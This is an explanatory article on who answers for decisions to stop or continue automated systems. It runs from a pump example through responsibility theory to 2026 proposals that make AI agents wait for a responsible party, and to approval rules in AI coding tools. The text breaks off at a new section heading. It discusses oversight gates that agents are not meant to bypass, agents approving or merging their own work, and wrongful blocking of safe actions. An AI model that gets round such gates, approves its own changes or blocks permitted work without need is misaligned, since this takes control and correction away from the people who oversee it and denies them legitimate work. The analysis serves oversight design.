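# Who is accountable when an automated system is stopped or allowed to continue: how safety standards assign responsibility

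## What it means to assign responsibility for stopping or continuing

Automated systems that can injure people or lose large sums of money usually have some means of stopping them. Chemical plants have shutdown systems, trading firms have limits that reject an order before it reaches the market, and a driverless car can pull over. Safety standards, laws and company policies govern when such a stop happens, who may order or prevent it, and who answers for the result. An execution decision is the choice to block, stop or allow an automated system's action. In recent proposals for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), responsibility anchoring means fixing in advance which identifiable person, role or organisation answers for such a decision. That party is called the responsibility anchor. The practice is much older than the term, which established standards bodies do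 not appear to use.

### One pump, four outcomes

For example, a small plant might use a pump to push solvent through a pipe. A sensor measures the pressure, and a controller cuts power to the motor when the reading passes a set limit. The controller is a gate, meaning a mechanism that an action must pass before it can take effect. The plant also applies a default-block, which prevents the pump from starting until the sensor gives a normal reading. An operator in the control room can override the controller by turning a key to keep the pump running. The operator can also switch the pump from automatic to manual. This is a handover, because control (and perhaps responsibility) passes from the machine to a person.

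Either the pressure is dangerous or it isn't, and either the pump stops or it runs on. That gives four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happened | Who might have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly stopped | The pressure was dangerous and the pump stopped | The supervisor, for the lost output; whoever let the pressure rise |
| Wrongly stopped | The sensor had drifted and nothing was the matter | The technician who looks after the sensor, the engineer who set the limit too low, the sensor's manufacturer |
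| Rightly continued | The pressure was normal and the pump ran on | Usually nobody, unless the operator used the key and has to show that this was more than luck |
| Wrongly continued | The pressure was dangerous and the pump ran on, because the controller failed or the operator overrode it | The operator, the manager who handed out the key, the engineer who set the limit too high, the company |

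The last row gets most of the attention because a burst pipe injures people and is then investigated. A wrong stop is usually recorded as a spoiled batch in the company's own accounts, although it can also injure people if the solvent was cooling something else.

### Four kinds of responsibility, and two things that are not responsibility

The technician and the company in that table would "answer" in different ways. Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four meanings of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O".

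Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. An actor has it if their conduct was a cause of the outcome, even a minor one, meaning that it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to bring the outcome about. Suppose a relief valve was stuck because a technician had skipped its inspection, and a pipe burst when the operator turned the key. Both people are causes of the burst, because the pipe would have held if either had acted differently.

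Role responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues propose four checks on whether a role makes sense: the description is clear, the role suits the context, the person can carry it out with the support available, and it doesn't conflict with the person's other duties. An operator's role fails the last check if the job description requires stopping the pump when in doubt but the operator's bonus depends on output.

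Legal liability means exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. To establish negligence in common-law countries, the injured party must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Crimes generally require a forbidden act together with intention, recklessness or knowledge. Liability in this scheme is always retrospective, because there is nothing to claim for until harm has occurred, so an operator who overrides the controller without causing harm owes nobody compensation.

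Moral responsibility has two levels, attribution and blame. The burst is attributable to the operator if the operator was a cause of it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. Blame also requires that the operator fell short of a moral duty or of the care people expect from one another.

Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, but not sufficient for either. At least one case doesn't fit this view easily. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence, and Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, accept that this vicarious responsibility can exist without any causal contribution.

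Only some kinds of responsibility apply to machines. An AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but it cannot have legal duties because no legal system recognises it as a person. On the York account, it cannot have moral duties either, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. The same surely holds for a pump controller. When a machine fails to produce an output, Porter and colleagues write "omission*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from a human omission. An inquiry into fault has to look beyond the machine to people and institutions.

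Authority is the recognised right to make or reverse an execution decision, and it is distinct from all four. The technician who skipped the inspection helped cause the burst but had no authority over the pump. If the plant reserves the key for a manager, the operator might have authority to stop the pump but not to override the controller.

Accountability is different again. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a useful definition from the study of public administration. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgment. The actor must also be at risk of consequences, even if nobody imposes them. A log of who turned the key therefore provides accountability only if someone reads it who can question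 the operator and act on the answers. The controller is a form of control rather than accountability, because it restricts what the operator can do but nobody has to explain anything to it.

People often have authority without accountability, or the reverse. For example, an owner may be able to order a pump to keep running without answering to anyone, while an operator may have to write a report on every automatic stop but have no power to prevent one.

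In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues define moral responsibility by answerability rather than blame. A person is answerable for something if it is fair to ask them to justify it, and any praise or blame depends on the reasons they give. The paper chooses this definition because good safety practice relies on people reporting incidents without fear, and because some danger remains even after diligent work. Someone must accept or refuse this residual risk, which is the risk that remains after protective measures.

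### Standards, rules and policies

A safety standard is a published document that sets requirements for designing, testing, running and maintaining something so that the risk stays tolerable. A committee of specialists at a standards body normally writes it. ISO 26262, for instance, covers the electronics in cars, and DO-178C covers the software in aircraft. Compliance with standards is voluntary, according to the US International Trade Administration's account of the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. The agreement treats technical regulations, which firms must obey, as a separate category.

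Suppose a document requires a named manager to approve every override of the pump. Who can enforce that requirement depends on the kind of document. If it is a voluntary standard, the company can decline to adopt it, and no inspector can prosecute for that alone. If it is a law or regulation, an inspector can prosecute the company for failing to comply. If it is company policy, an operator who ignores it may be fired, but the company can rewrite the policy, and people who live near the plant generally can't enforce it.

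A standard's provision on who approves overrides can have legal consequences even when the standard is voluntary. A law can refer to the standard, and a customer can write it into a contract, although contractual duties apply between the parties who signed and hardly ever protect outsiders. Courts also look at standards when they judge whether someone took reasonable care. Ryan and colleagues warn engineers that departing from good-practice standards can bring sanctions even where no law requires compliance, while a person who has diligently followed them has a good argument against a claim based on fault.

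Binding law can be quite general. The UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets broad duties towards employees and anyone else an organisation's work may affect, with criminal sanctions for organisational failures. It leaves much of the detail to the company, including who has the authority to stop a system or let it continue. Manufacturers and operators of dangerous systems typically record such details in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case shows which role is meant to manage each risk, and after an accident lawyers use it to find out how the risk went uncontrolled.

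### Why name someone beforehand

One argument for assigning responsibility before an accident, rather than working out who was at fault afterwards, is that people take more care when they expect to explain themselves. Bovens holds that many actors anticipate a forum's disapproval and adjust what they do, and experiments on accountability have tested how far this is true. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, adds that incentives are less likely to work when they attach to things people could not reasonably believe they were responsible for.

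After the event, someone has to explain what happened, and a party that knows beforehand it will have to do so has reason to keep records. Injured people also need redress, which requires a defendant they can find and who can pay.

Naming one responsible party will seldom serve all these purposes, because each can point to a different party. The operator is best placed to take care in the moment, the engineer can explain why the limit was set where it is, and the company has the money to compensate anyone harmed.

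Naming a party is also supposed to solve two older problems. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible for what they control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns a house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is. But a machine that changes its own rules during use may do something that no manual described and no manufacturer could have predicted. This leaves a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible.

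The pump with a fixed pressure limit does not have this gap, because an engineer chose the limit and anyone can look it up. Replacing the fixed limit with a neural network that keeps learning from plant data creates the gap.

Matthias gives the example of a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but took much less precaution against false alarms. Matthias grants that a false alarm can do serious financial, practical and emotional damage. But he argues that the programmer pushed the errors towards the less dangerous side, which was the best anyone could do, and so cannot justly be held responsible for them if the system's limits were known beforehand. The same reasoning would cover a pump controller that stops at the slightest doubt. It would excuse the designer for every wrong stop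 and leave the people harmed with nobody to turn to. Matthias also rejects the remedy of having an expert check each result, because the machine exists for places where no expert is available.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* contains the argument that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Ryan and colleagues discuss a similar view, that a gap may be welcome because it spares individuals unfair blame. They reject it, arguing that unclear responsibilities expose people to unfair blame and make it harder to learn from mistakes.

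Matthias's argument also seems much stronger for single outputs than for the decision to use the machine. In a footnote about lifts that learn traffic patterns, he accepts that the maker might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings. If so, someone can be held responsible for putting a learning controller in charge of the pump, and for how readily it stops, even when no one can fairly be held responsible for a particular stop.

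Naming a person as responsible does not give that person control, though. Porter and colleagues describe how the nearest human operator can become a "liability sink", absorbing legal liability for failures that began far upstream, or a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for them. Their check on whether a role is achievable guards against this. If the operator has two seconds to judge a reading that the designers could not interpret, naming the operator as responsible shifts the unfairness without removing it.

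The other problem is that too many people are involved. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to assign moral responsibility to any of them. Porter and colleagues describe a fictional case in which a crewless ship loses its link to the shore. Its cameras are caked in salt, its collision-avoidance system fails to classify a vessel ahead, and the ship holds its course. Several of the other vessel's crew die. Porter and colleagues assume that the communications provider, the remote operator, the ship's owner, its manufacturer, the sensor manufacturer and the company behind the collision-avoidance system all had legal duties relating to this one wrongful continuation.

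Each of the six could blame the other five. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines a common excuse in such situations, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If this excuses one person, it excuses everyone, and no one is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient action been present. He also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. For example, it may be impossible to say who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but quite possible to say who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well.

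Bovens describes four options for a forum that still wants someone to answer for what happened. It can hold accountable the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens finds the last option the most morally adequate. It is also the most laborious, because the forum must work out what each person contributed, which is what made the problem hard.

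Thompson's remedy is to appoint overseers in advance, specific people to monitor how an organisation works and change it or recommend changes. If they fail, everyone knows whom to blame, even when the disaster was the work of many hands. He admits the irony that this adds more hands. Overseers should also be independent of the organisation, but much of what they need to know comes from colleagues inside it. Naming someone as responsible achieves little by itself. Thompson observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" after a failure typically suffer few consequences, and the search for anyone else responsible often ends there.

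### Why both errors need an owner

Everything so far leans towards the burst pipe. A little arithmetic shows why the spoiled batch needs an owner as well.

Suppose that letting the pump run causes harm H with probability p, and that stopping it costs C and removes the danger. Continuing then has an expected cost of pH. Stopping is cheaper when pH is greater than C, which is to say when

p > C/H

With H = 10,000,000 and C = 50,000 (illustrative figures, in any currency), the threshold is only 0.5%. If the probability of a burst is 1%, stopping is therefore the right decision on the evidence, even though the pipe would have held 99 times out of 100. A manager who judges operators by what the pressure really was, the way the table above sorts outcomes, will count those 99 sensible stops as mistakes, and the operators will notice that they are being judged this way.

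Operators do not pay H or C themselves, of course. They feel some fraction of each, through fines, bonuses, dismissal or an unpleasant meeting. Let a be the decider's share of the harm and b the decider's share of the stopping cost. The decider now compares apH with bC, and stops when

p > (b/a)(C/H)

If the decider bears a tenth of the harm and the whole cost of stopping (a = 0.1, b = 1), the threshold rises to 5%. At a risk of 2%, the decider weighs an expected harm of 20,000 against a cost of 50,000 and leaves the pump running, although the total expected harm is 200,000, four times the cost of stopping. If the decider instead bears all of the harm and a tenth of the cost (a = 1, b = 0.1), the threshold drops to 0.05%. At a risk of 0.2%, the decider weighs an expected harm of 20,000 against a cost of 5,000 and stops the pump, although stopping costs 50,000 in total.

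Only the ratio of the shares affects the threshold. Someone who bears 1% of both the stopping cost and the harm has the same 0.5% threshold as someone who bears all of both, though perhaps less reason to pay attention. Very unequal shares lead to poor decisions. Someone who bears the full cost of stopping but less than 0.5% of the harm would keep the pump running even if the burst were certain, while someone who bears some of the harm but none of the stopping cost would stop at the slightest sign of danger.

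Such ratios arise by accident when several forums judge an official by different criteria, which Bovens calls the "problem of many eyes." At the plant, the production manager asks about stops and so sets b, while the safety inspector asks about leaks and so sets a, and they may never look at the ratio. Making one manager answer for lost output and another for injuries doesn't fix this, because the person with a hand on the key still decides by his or her own shares. Whoever has the authority to stop or continue has to answer for both errors.

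The model assumes that deciders minimise their own expected cost, but real operators may care about the neighbours, follow rules out of habit, or dread blame far more than any fine. It also assumes that stopping ends the danger. This is usually reasonable for a pump, because a pump at rest is in a safe state, meaning it can stay there without unacceptable danger. But an aircraft cannot stop in flight, and for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, C may be nearly as large as H.

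## Proposals that make AI agents wait for a responsible party

An AI agent that can spend money, switch on equipment or rewrite a company's software normally acts as soon as it has chosen what to do, unless someone interrupts it. Several proposals from 2026 would instead hold risky actions until a responsible party or a fixed rule allows them. The proposals differ widely in how close they come to naming that party. None is an established standard, and none reports a test on a working system, but companies that sell AI coding tools already offer products in which an agent's work waits until somebody approves it.

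### A battery that may not discharge

Jing (Linda) Liu, an independent researcher, published two connected proposals in January 2026. Liu (2026), in *LERA*, argues that automated systems have parts for setting goals, optimising, acting and learning from feedback, but no part that decides whether to act at all. Human review usually sits outside the system. Staff under time pressure can skip an approval or record it afterwards, and an emergency stop only helps once the action is under way. Liu calls this arrangement "default-execute" and wants default-block in its place. (The name LERA has two expansions in the paper, "Judgment–Governance Architecture" and "Linda Energy Reliability Architecture".)

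Suppose an AI agent runs a large battery on the power grid, and at the evening peak it proposes to discharge the battery at full power. The proposal goes to LERA-J, the judgment layer, which can draw on forecasts, written rules and the opinion of a human engineer. LERA-J only signals whether the discharge may go ahead and cannot operate the battery itself.

That signal goes to LERA-G, the governance gate. Every route to the battery passes through this gate, which keeps the circuit dead until it receives a valid signal from LERA-J. The agent cannot change this by being more confident or by repeating the command. In Liu's notation, the execution E is defined only if the authorisation G(J) has come through. Liu compares the gate to a circuit breaker and an industrial safety interlock, so engineers would recognise the principle. It would be new to apply it to any automated system whose actions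 nobody can undo.

The discharge then meets a further check. Liu (2026), in *Establishing Structural Execution Boundaries for Irreversible AI Actions*, describes the World Reliability Ruleset, or WRS, a list of constraints that are each either satisfied or violated. An action may proceed only if

c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ = true

where each c is one constraint and ∧ means "and". Two axioms produce this formula. Under the default-block axiom, an action that might do irreversible harm stays blocked unless it violates no constraint. Under the single-veto axiom, one violation is enough to block it, whatever else speaks in its favour. Some constraints form a fixed core, and others belong to a field such as energy or transport. The field-specific constraints can add vetoes but never permissions. Liu's example for energy is a veto that applies when temperature differences between battery cells exceed a safety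 parameter, regardless of how much power the grid wants. If that has happened in the battery above, the discharge does not take place.

If the plant manager approves the discharge anyway, WRS still blocks it, because human approval cannot lift a veto, even on an action that a person starts through the system. Liu gives two reasons for this rule. Reviewers often see a decision late, when refusing has become expensive, so they tend to approve it. And a person whose approval is on file but who has no real power to stop the system becomes a "liability sink".

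These are good reasons to distrust approval as a safeguard against wrongly continuing, but they are less persuasive for wrong stops. If the temperature sensor has drifted, the manager may know that the reading is false and be right to want the power. WRS gives the manager no way to act on this knowledge until somebody repairs the sensor or changes the rule, so in practice the power over wrong stops passes to whoever maintains the sensor and whoever chose the parameter.

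The single-veto rule also makes wrong stops more common as the list of constraints grows. If each of n checks wrongly reports a violation with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance of blocking a safe action is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each of 20 checks wrongly blocks 1% of safe actions, the system blocks about 18% of safe actions overall. These figures are illustrative, and sensor errors are often correlated, which would lower the percentage. But a dangerous action can proceed only if every relevant check misses it.

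Liu would probably not be troubled by the 18%, because WRS rules out weighing probabilities once harm is irreversible. In the stopping-threshold formula from the previous section, this means treating the harm H as infinite, so that any chance of it justifies a stop. But the safety parameter for the battery cells is itself a threshold. Some engineer decided that a small temperature difference was tolerable and a larger one was not, presumably by considering how likely a fire was at each. The yes-or-no rule moves that judgment from operators to designers, and someone must still be accountable for it.

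Liu mostly assumes that the gate cannot be bypassed. WRS suggests hardware interlocks and firmware gates as possible ways to ensure this, but an appendix excludes any system that can rewrite or bypass its own boundary. The guarantee therefore covers only systems for which someone has already solved the problem of preventing bypass.

### Who answers for a blocked action

Liu holds that responsibility for irreversible consequences must rest with people or with institutions that people govern. Yet LERA leaves the choice of who or what makes the judgment to governance. It also doesn't require the judgment to be correct, only that nothing can happen without it. A company could comply by giving the role to its safety director, a committee or a junior employee on the night shift.

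Liu writes that WRS neither defines how responsibility forms nor allocates authority, and that it leaves responsibility anchoring to LERA when the two work together. For operational details, the paper refers to a companion document, *The World Reliability Ruleset (WRS): A Technical Specification Supporting the Structural Execution Boundary Framework*, which Liu says covers "responsibility anchoring" and "emergency override mode switching". The reference list describes it as a 2026 technical report and gives no address for it.

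The main paper insists that no authority can override a constraint, but it doesn't say whether the emergency override suspends a veto or, if so, who may switch it on. The core constraints raise a similar difficulty, since Liu describes their properties (universal, invariant, non-negotiable) but leaves their wording to the specification.

Under the WRS paper's rule, accountability arises only when the system permits an action, and then attaches to whoever "authorized, implemented, or enabled" the execution path. For the battery, that could mean the manager, the installer, the software supplier and the company that owns the site, which again raises the problem of many hands. Liu writes that when the system blocks an action, "no responsibility for real-world harm is incurred", because no physical commitment has occurred.

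But suppose a hospital depends on the battery that evening, and its lights go out because the discharge was blocked. Under this rule, nobody is accountable for the harm that blocking contributed to. Perhaps Liu means only that nobody is accountable for the harm the blocked action would have done, which would be reasonable. The paper goes further in places, though, stating that "if execution is blocked, no harm occurs". This is false for several of the systems Liu lists as needing the ruleset, including power grids and life-support devices. For example, blocking a ventilator from delivering the next breath can harm the patient.

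Liu acknowledges that WRS does not guarantee availability, and describes a permanently blocked system as a governance choice that puts avoiding irreversible harm ahead of continued operation. That choice is sensible for a machine that is safe while idle, but blocking a ventilator causes the kind of irreversible harm the choice is meant to avoid.

One reply would be to treat stopping as an action that must pass the same checks. Then the ventilator could fail the checks for both continuing and stopping, even though it has to do one or the other. Someone would need to specify a fallback, such as holding the last approved settings and calling a nurse. Vetoes can't supply one because they can only forbid actions. The same limit would apply to a driverless car that needs to pull over.

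WRS would at least leave a usable record. It logs each request with the result and the constraints it satisfied or violated, so an investigator could see which rule kept the hospital without power. As with the pump key log, someone who can act on the record still has to read it.

LERA Institute's *Standards Initiative* is a web page that promotes common terms for these ideas. It states that the initiative does not currently claim to be a certification system, a legal standard or a body with authority to set standards. Its list of governance terms includes "Responsibility Anchoring" and "Stop / Continue Decision", but the page does not define either term.

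### Nine questions and their owners

The South Korean company AnnaSoft (2026) proposes in *The 9-Question Protocol for Responsible AI Actions* that an AI agent must not act until it has answers to nine questions, each of which belongs to a particular party. The protocol uses "manufacturer" broadly enough to include a platform operator or other firm that defines an action without building the hardware. A later post, *Physical AI Safety*, revises the scheme for smart homes.

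The idea borrows from Matter, a technical standard that lets smart-home devices of different brands work together. A Matter device can carry fixed labels, which only the manufacturer can write or change, and user labels, which the owner can edit. AnnaSoft would have manufacturers use the fixed labels to declare hazards and limits, as in a user manual. The user label would record why the owner wants the action, such as to warm the bedroom before a child goes to sleep. The agent connects these declarations and is not allowed to guess a missing one.

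The table gives the nine questions, the parties the later post assigns to them, and the answers for an example action called "Keep Warm". The observation layer consists of the sensors and the software that reports their readings. AnnaSoft holds the manufacturer that designed this layer responsible for it.

| Question | Who must answer | Answer for "Keep Warm" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the intent? | User or manufacturer | Keep something warm |
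| 2. What physically happens? | Manufacturer | Hardware output 21 operates |
| 3. Which boundary must it never cross? | Manufacturer | Attended use only, ten minutes at most, no switching off above 45°C |
| 4. In what context is it valid? | User | Arriving home |
| 5. What event has occurred? | Manufacturer or observation layer | A specified sensor condition |
| 6. How far has it reached its goal? | Manufacturer or observation layer | Stop on reaching 60°C |
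| 7. For how long can anyone be responsible for it? | Manufacturer or observation layer | 600 seconds |
| 8. Does starting affect anything else? | Manufacturer or user | Not together with action 23 |
| 9. Does stopping cause a problem? | Manufacturer or user | Needs a safe shutdown, and must not stop while a link is connected |

Question 9 is the one WRS lacks. AnnaSoft distinguishes a momentary action, such as a single press of a button, from a sustained one, such as heating, and treats stopping a sustained action as a separate decision. For example, whoever sells a heater must consider what happens when it turns off as well as when it turns on. The earlier text does not apply this consistently. It also requires the system to block or halt whenever observations are insufficient, which assumes that halting is safe.

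The later post holds a manufacturer responsible when an accident follows from a hazard it knew about but did not declare. For example, a user might ask for the heater to come on at a child's bedtime, and the agent might turn it on because the manufacturer never declared that the heater needs someone present. Under the post's proposal, the agent's developer is responsible if the agent acts on a pattern it has noticed without the user's approval, or settles a conflict between two declarations by itself. Users are responsible for the decisions they have actually made.

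This allocation is clear but probably too simple. Under the protocol's main rule, an unanswered question blocks the action, so a heater with no declared boundary should never have started. An agent that ran it anyway broke the rule, and the developer built that agent. In the bedtime case, the manufacturer and the developer have therefore both failed, and a court would probably examine both. The post also leaves open whose label prevails when several household members share a device.

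Human approval counts for much more here than under WRS. In another of the post's examples, an automatic cat feeder has a declared maximum of two meals a day, and the user has already pressed the button twice when the scheduled evening meal is due. The agent should point out the limit and ask whether to proceed. If the user agrees, the user is responsible for the consequences. Under WRS the feeder would stay shut. The earlier AnnaSoft text is closer to WRS, since it calls the manufacturer's boundary inviolable and non-negotiable. A third meal will do the cat little harm, but neither version has a rule that distinguishes a limit like this, which a user may waive, from limits on a heater that could start a fire.

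### A heater that may not be switched off

The answers for "Keep Warm" contradict one another. The agent must stop heating at 60°C, but it must not switch off above 45°C. It must also end the action after 600 seconds, whatever the temperature. The post explains each of these fields without mentioning the conflict.

The conflict appears only if the device heats fast enough. If it starts at 20°C and warms at a steady 2°C a minute, it reaches only 40°C after ten minutes, so the 600-second time limit ends the action without conflict. At 3°C a minute, it passes 45°C after a little over eight minutes and reaches 50°C at ten minutes, when the time limit requires a stop that the 45°C rule forbids. At 5°C a minute, it reaches 60°C after eight minutes, when the target requires a stop that the 45°C rule forbids. If the agent obeys the 45°C rule and keeps heating, the device reaches 70°C at ten minutes,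 when the time limit also requires a stop. Any steady rate above 2.5°C a minute leads to a contradiction, but a manufacturer that tested the device only in a cold garage might never see it.

The manufacturer may plausibly have intended the fields to mean "stop heating at 60°C, but don't cut the power until it has cooled to 45°C", because some hot equipment needs its fan to keep running after the heating element turns off. The safe shutdown requirement would fit this reading. However, the example gives the agent only one hardware output to control, and the post paraphrases the rule simply as not turning off above 45°C. An agent that is not allowed to guess cannot adopt this interpretation on its own.

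The manufacturer has to resolve the conflict between the 45°C rule and the 600-second limit, since both are based on its knowledge of the device. Only the manufacturer knows why switching off at 50°C would be dangerous, or whether the time limit should take priority because it is meant to work even when the sensors fail. It is less clear who is responsible for the 60°C target, because the protocol lets users say how much is enough. If the user chose 60°C, the agent can ask for a lower figure, but if it was a factory setting, the manufacturer made that mistake too. AnnaSoft broadly supports this answer, since the earlier text requires manufacturers to keep removing unresolved questions through design until none remain.

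The manufacturer also has to do this before the device is hot. An agent that compares the fields at the start can refuse to run "Keep Warm" and leave the heater cold, which is a safe state. An agent that notices the problem at 60°C has no permitted action left. The post's rule for clashing declarations is to return the decision to the user, who doesn't know why the 45°C rule exists but would be responsible for the choice. If the agent chooses for itself, the developer is responsible. Nothing in the rule makes the manufacturer responsible in either case, even though that company wrote the contradictory fields.

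The example is also evidence that nine questions are not enough. Every question has an answer here, so a check only for blank answers would let the heater start. Under the earlier text, the agent should also reveal conflicts among the answers, which is better, but there is no order of priority for resolving them. The later post is presented as an exploratory design memo rather than a finished standard, and it includes the caveat that nobody has proved the nine questions sufficient.

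### The right to accept what risk remains

A proposed change to a company's software can usually wait, which makes it an easier case than a hot heater. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, examine who should approve such a change when agents wrote it. (Mingyi Liu, the second author, is not the author of LERA.) Wang and Liu argue that agents can write code quickly and with little human effort, but a limited number of people must still decide whether the result is good enough.

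They define a Responsibility Anchor as a person or an established organisational role with "formal authority to accept or reject residual risk". That authority covers either the official version of the software, called the baseline, or one important part of it. A head of security could be an anchor if the job includes the right to refuse a release. An agent can write, test and recommend a change, but cannot be the anchor. The definition ties the role to the risk that remains after testing, so the anchor does not need to have written or commissioned the code.

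An organisation has a single anchor if one party can accept or reject the risk for the whole baseline and overrule everyone else under the existing rules. It has multiple anchors if at least two parties have rights to accept or reject risk that the others can't normally take away. The number of people or agents doesn't matter. A founder who goes from one coding agent to twenty is still the only anchor, while two engineers are both anchors if each has an independent veto over part of the product.

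Some changes need only one anchor even in a multi-anchor organisation. If K is the set of anchors whose acceptance a change x requires, then

Accept(x) = Accept₁(x) ∧ Accept₂(x) ∧ … for every anchor in K

and the change enters the baseline only if it has also passed the engineering checks. The formula has the same shape as the WRS veto, except that each term is now the decision of a person or an office.

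Wang and Liu consider a small change to an ordering system in which orders are either "active" or "cancelled". The company wants to add the status "expired" for orders that closed automatically because the customer did not pay in time. Agents can quickly add the new status throughout the code, but a payment may arrive after an order has expired, and older apps may not be able to handle the new status. One anchor is responsible for what order statuses mean and another for how payments work, so both must accept the change.

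The change can get stuck for different reasons. If no test covers the late payment, the change fails for lack of evidence, however well the code runs otherwise. If nobody legitimately holds the payments role, no valid path to acceptance exists. If the payments anchor exists but hasn't decided yet, Wang and Liu classify the change as "acceptance pending" and do not count it as a failure. Liu's governance gate would stay closed in all of these cases, so they would look alike. A manager needs to tell them apart to know whether to commission a test, appoint someone or call the anchor.

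Wang and Liu would identify the actual anchor by comparing the written rules, the technical permissions and what people do in practice. A software administrator, for example, may be able to merge any change without having the authority to accept a business risk for the company. If the evidence conflicts, the change cannot be validly accepted until someone settles who has the authority. This test is more demanding than anything in LERA or WRS, which require that the position exist but give no method for identifying who holds it.

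The framework deals less well with the harm that waiting can cause. Rejecting "expired" leaves the shop with slightly muddled records, but delaying a repair to a security hole leaves customers exposed, and any required anchor can cause that delay by being on holiday. An anchor for the whole baseline is arguably also accountable for leaving it unchanged, but the acceptance formula records only whether each anchor has accepted the new version. Wang and Liu exclude from their model substitute approvers, majority votes, conditional acceptance and emergency overrides, which an organisation would want when a refusal or an absence is dangerous.

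They do discuss absence in the single-anchor case. A well-designed system should be able to continue safely, reduce its own functions or wait in a controlled state while the anchor is away. For running systems, they allow an agent's freedom to shrink in steps instead of switching straight from permitted to blocked. The agent can go from acting automatically to needing human approval, then to read-only access and finally to a full stop. If older apps start failing after the release of "expired", an agent could count the affected customers and prepare a return to the previous version, but the anchor would still choose between going back and repairing the new version.

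A single anchor can also be overwhelmed. If agents produce 30 changes a day and the anchor can properly understand 10, the queue grows by 20 a day. Wang and Liu expect people in that position to rely on summaries and quick approvals, so they would keep the role but exercise less judgment. Wang and Liu present such claims as hypotheses for others to test, and the ordering system is an invented example.

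### Rules that coding tools already have

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), first posted in August 2026 and revised in September, is a useful source on rules already in force. Farrag and Saber collected 121 items of documentation and contract terms for AI coding tools, and mapped who may act, who must check and what record remains at each step from assigning a task to releasing the software. The study has not been peer reviewed. It covers what companies publish about their products, so it cannot show whether the products behave as described or what programmers do with them. Its claims that the documentation omits something also need caution, because later readers refuted five of the original eight.

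Programmers usually submit work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone approves and merges into the main version. According to GitHub's documentation, its Copilot cloud agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and a human must review and merge it. The person who asked the agent for the work cannot approve it either, so where a company requires approvals, a different reviewer has to give one. GitHub says this preserves the expected controls, since otherwise one person could write code through an agent and approve it as though it were somebody else's.

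The rule still allows an agent to carry out a merge that a person has authorised. GitHub offers an "agent merge" feature, in which a Copilot session fixes whatever is blocking a pull request and merges it once the platform's rules allow, but only if a user instructs it to.

The tools differ most in what happens at this point.

| Tool | Documented rule for merging or releasing an agent's work |
|---|---|
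| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request |
| Cursor | An agent may approve pull requests below a risk level that the user has set |
| Claude Code | In "auto mode" a second model blocks the merge of a pull request that no human has approved, until a person retries it manually. Outside that mode there is only advice to review |
| Devin | Human review is recommended before a merge. Each release through Devin's own hosting feature needs explicit approval |

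Claude Code's rule is nearly the reverse of a WRS veto, because a person can lift the block by retrying the action. This makes a wrong stop easy to correct and leaves the decision with an identifiable person, but it also lets someone in a hurry approve a bad change.

Cursor's arrangement is the hardest to reconcile with Wang and Liu's definition, because the agent forms the judgment and records an approval without authority to accept risk on anyone's behalf. Arguably, whoever set the risk level accepted a whole class of changes in advance. Cursor's terms of service support this reading, since they make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion the product makes. Farrag and Saber observe that this is legally consistent, because a person can delegate a task and stay responsible for it. They object that the approval takes the same form whether a person or an agent made the judgment,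 so nobody can check afterwards whether the user evaluated the change. GitHub's audit log has a field that marks an actor as an AI agent, but its published list of fields for a submitted review includes none for what the reviewer assessed.

Contract terms also vary with the customer. GitHub's terms for individuals require them to review, test and validate the output before they use it. The three documents for volume licence customers that Farrag and Saber searched contain no such duty. Large companies may still have a duty to take care under general law, but the contract gives them less guidance about who should do the checking.

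Default-block is often an optional setting. Farrag and Saber found 15 mechanisms that hold work back until a check has happened, but vendors state the default for only six. The researchers inferred the other nine defaults from the instructions, and concluded that GitHub's required approvals are off until a customer turns them on. In such cases, the administrator who configures the account decides whether an agent's work waits for anyone.

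By default, automated workflows on a Copilot pull request do not run until someone with the right permission clicks a button to approve them. Even when this requirement is on, that person can approve them without reading the code.

Farrag and Saber cite peer-reviewed measurements of pull requests written by agents, and describe them as consistent with the missing record of who checked what. They also cite studies of human reviewers that predate coding agents. In a sample of 570 code-review comments at Microsoft, 14% concerned defects and 29% concerned improvements to the code. In a study of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, components where reviewers had participated little had more defects after release, including those where reviewers had approved changes without discussion. This is a correlation, and the neglected components may have had other problems.

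## Industrial plants: who may bypass or order a safety shutdown

Software can usually wait for an approval, but a refinery or chemical plant often can't, so its owner installs equipment that stops the process automatically. The owner must then decide who may switch that equipment off.

### From sensor to safe state

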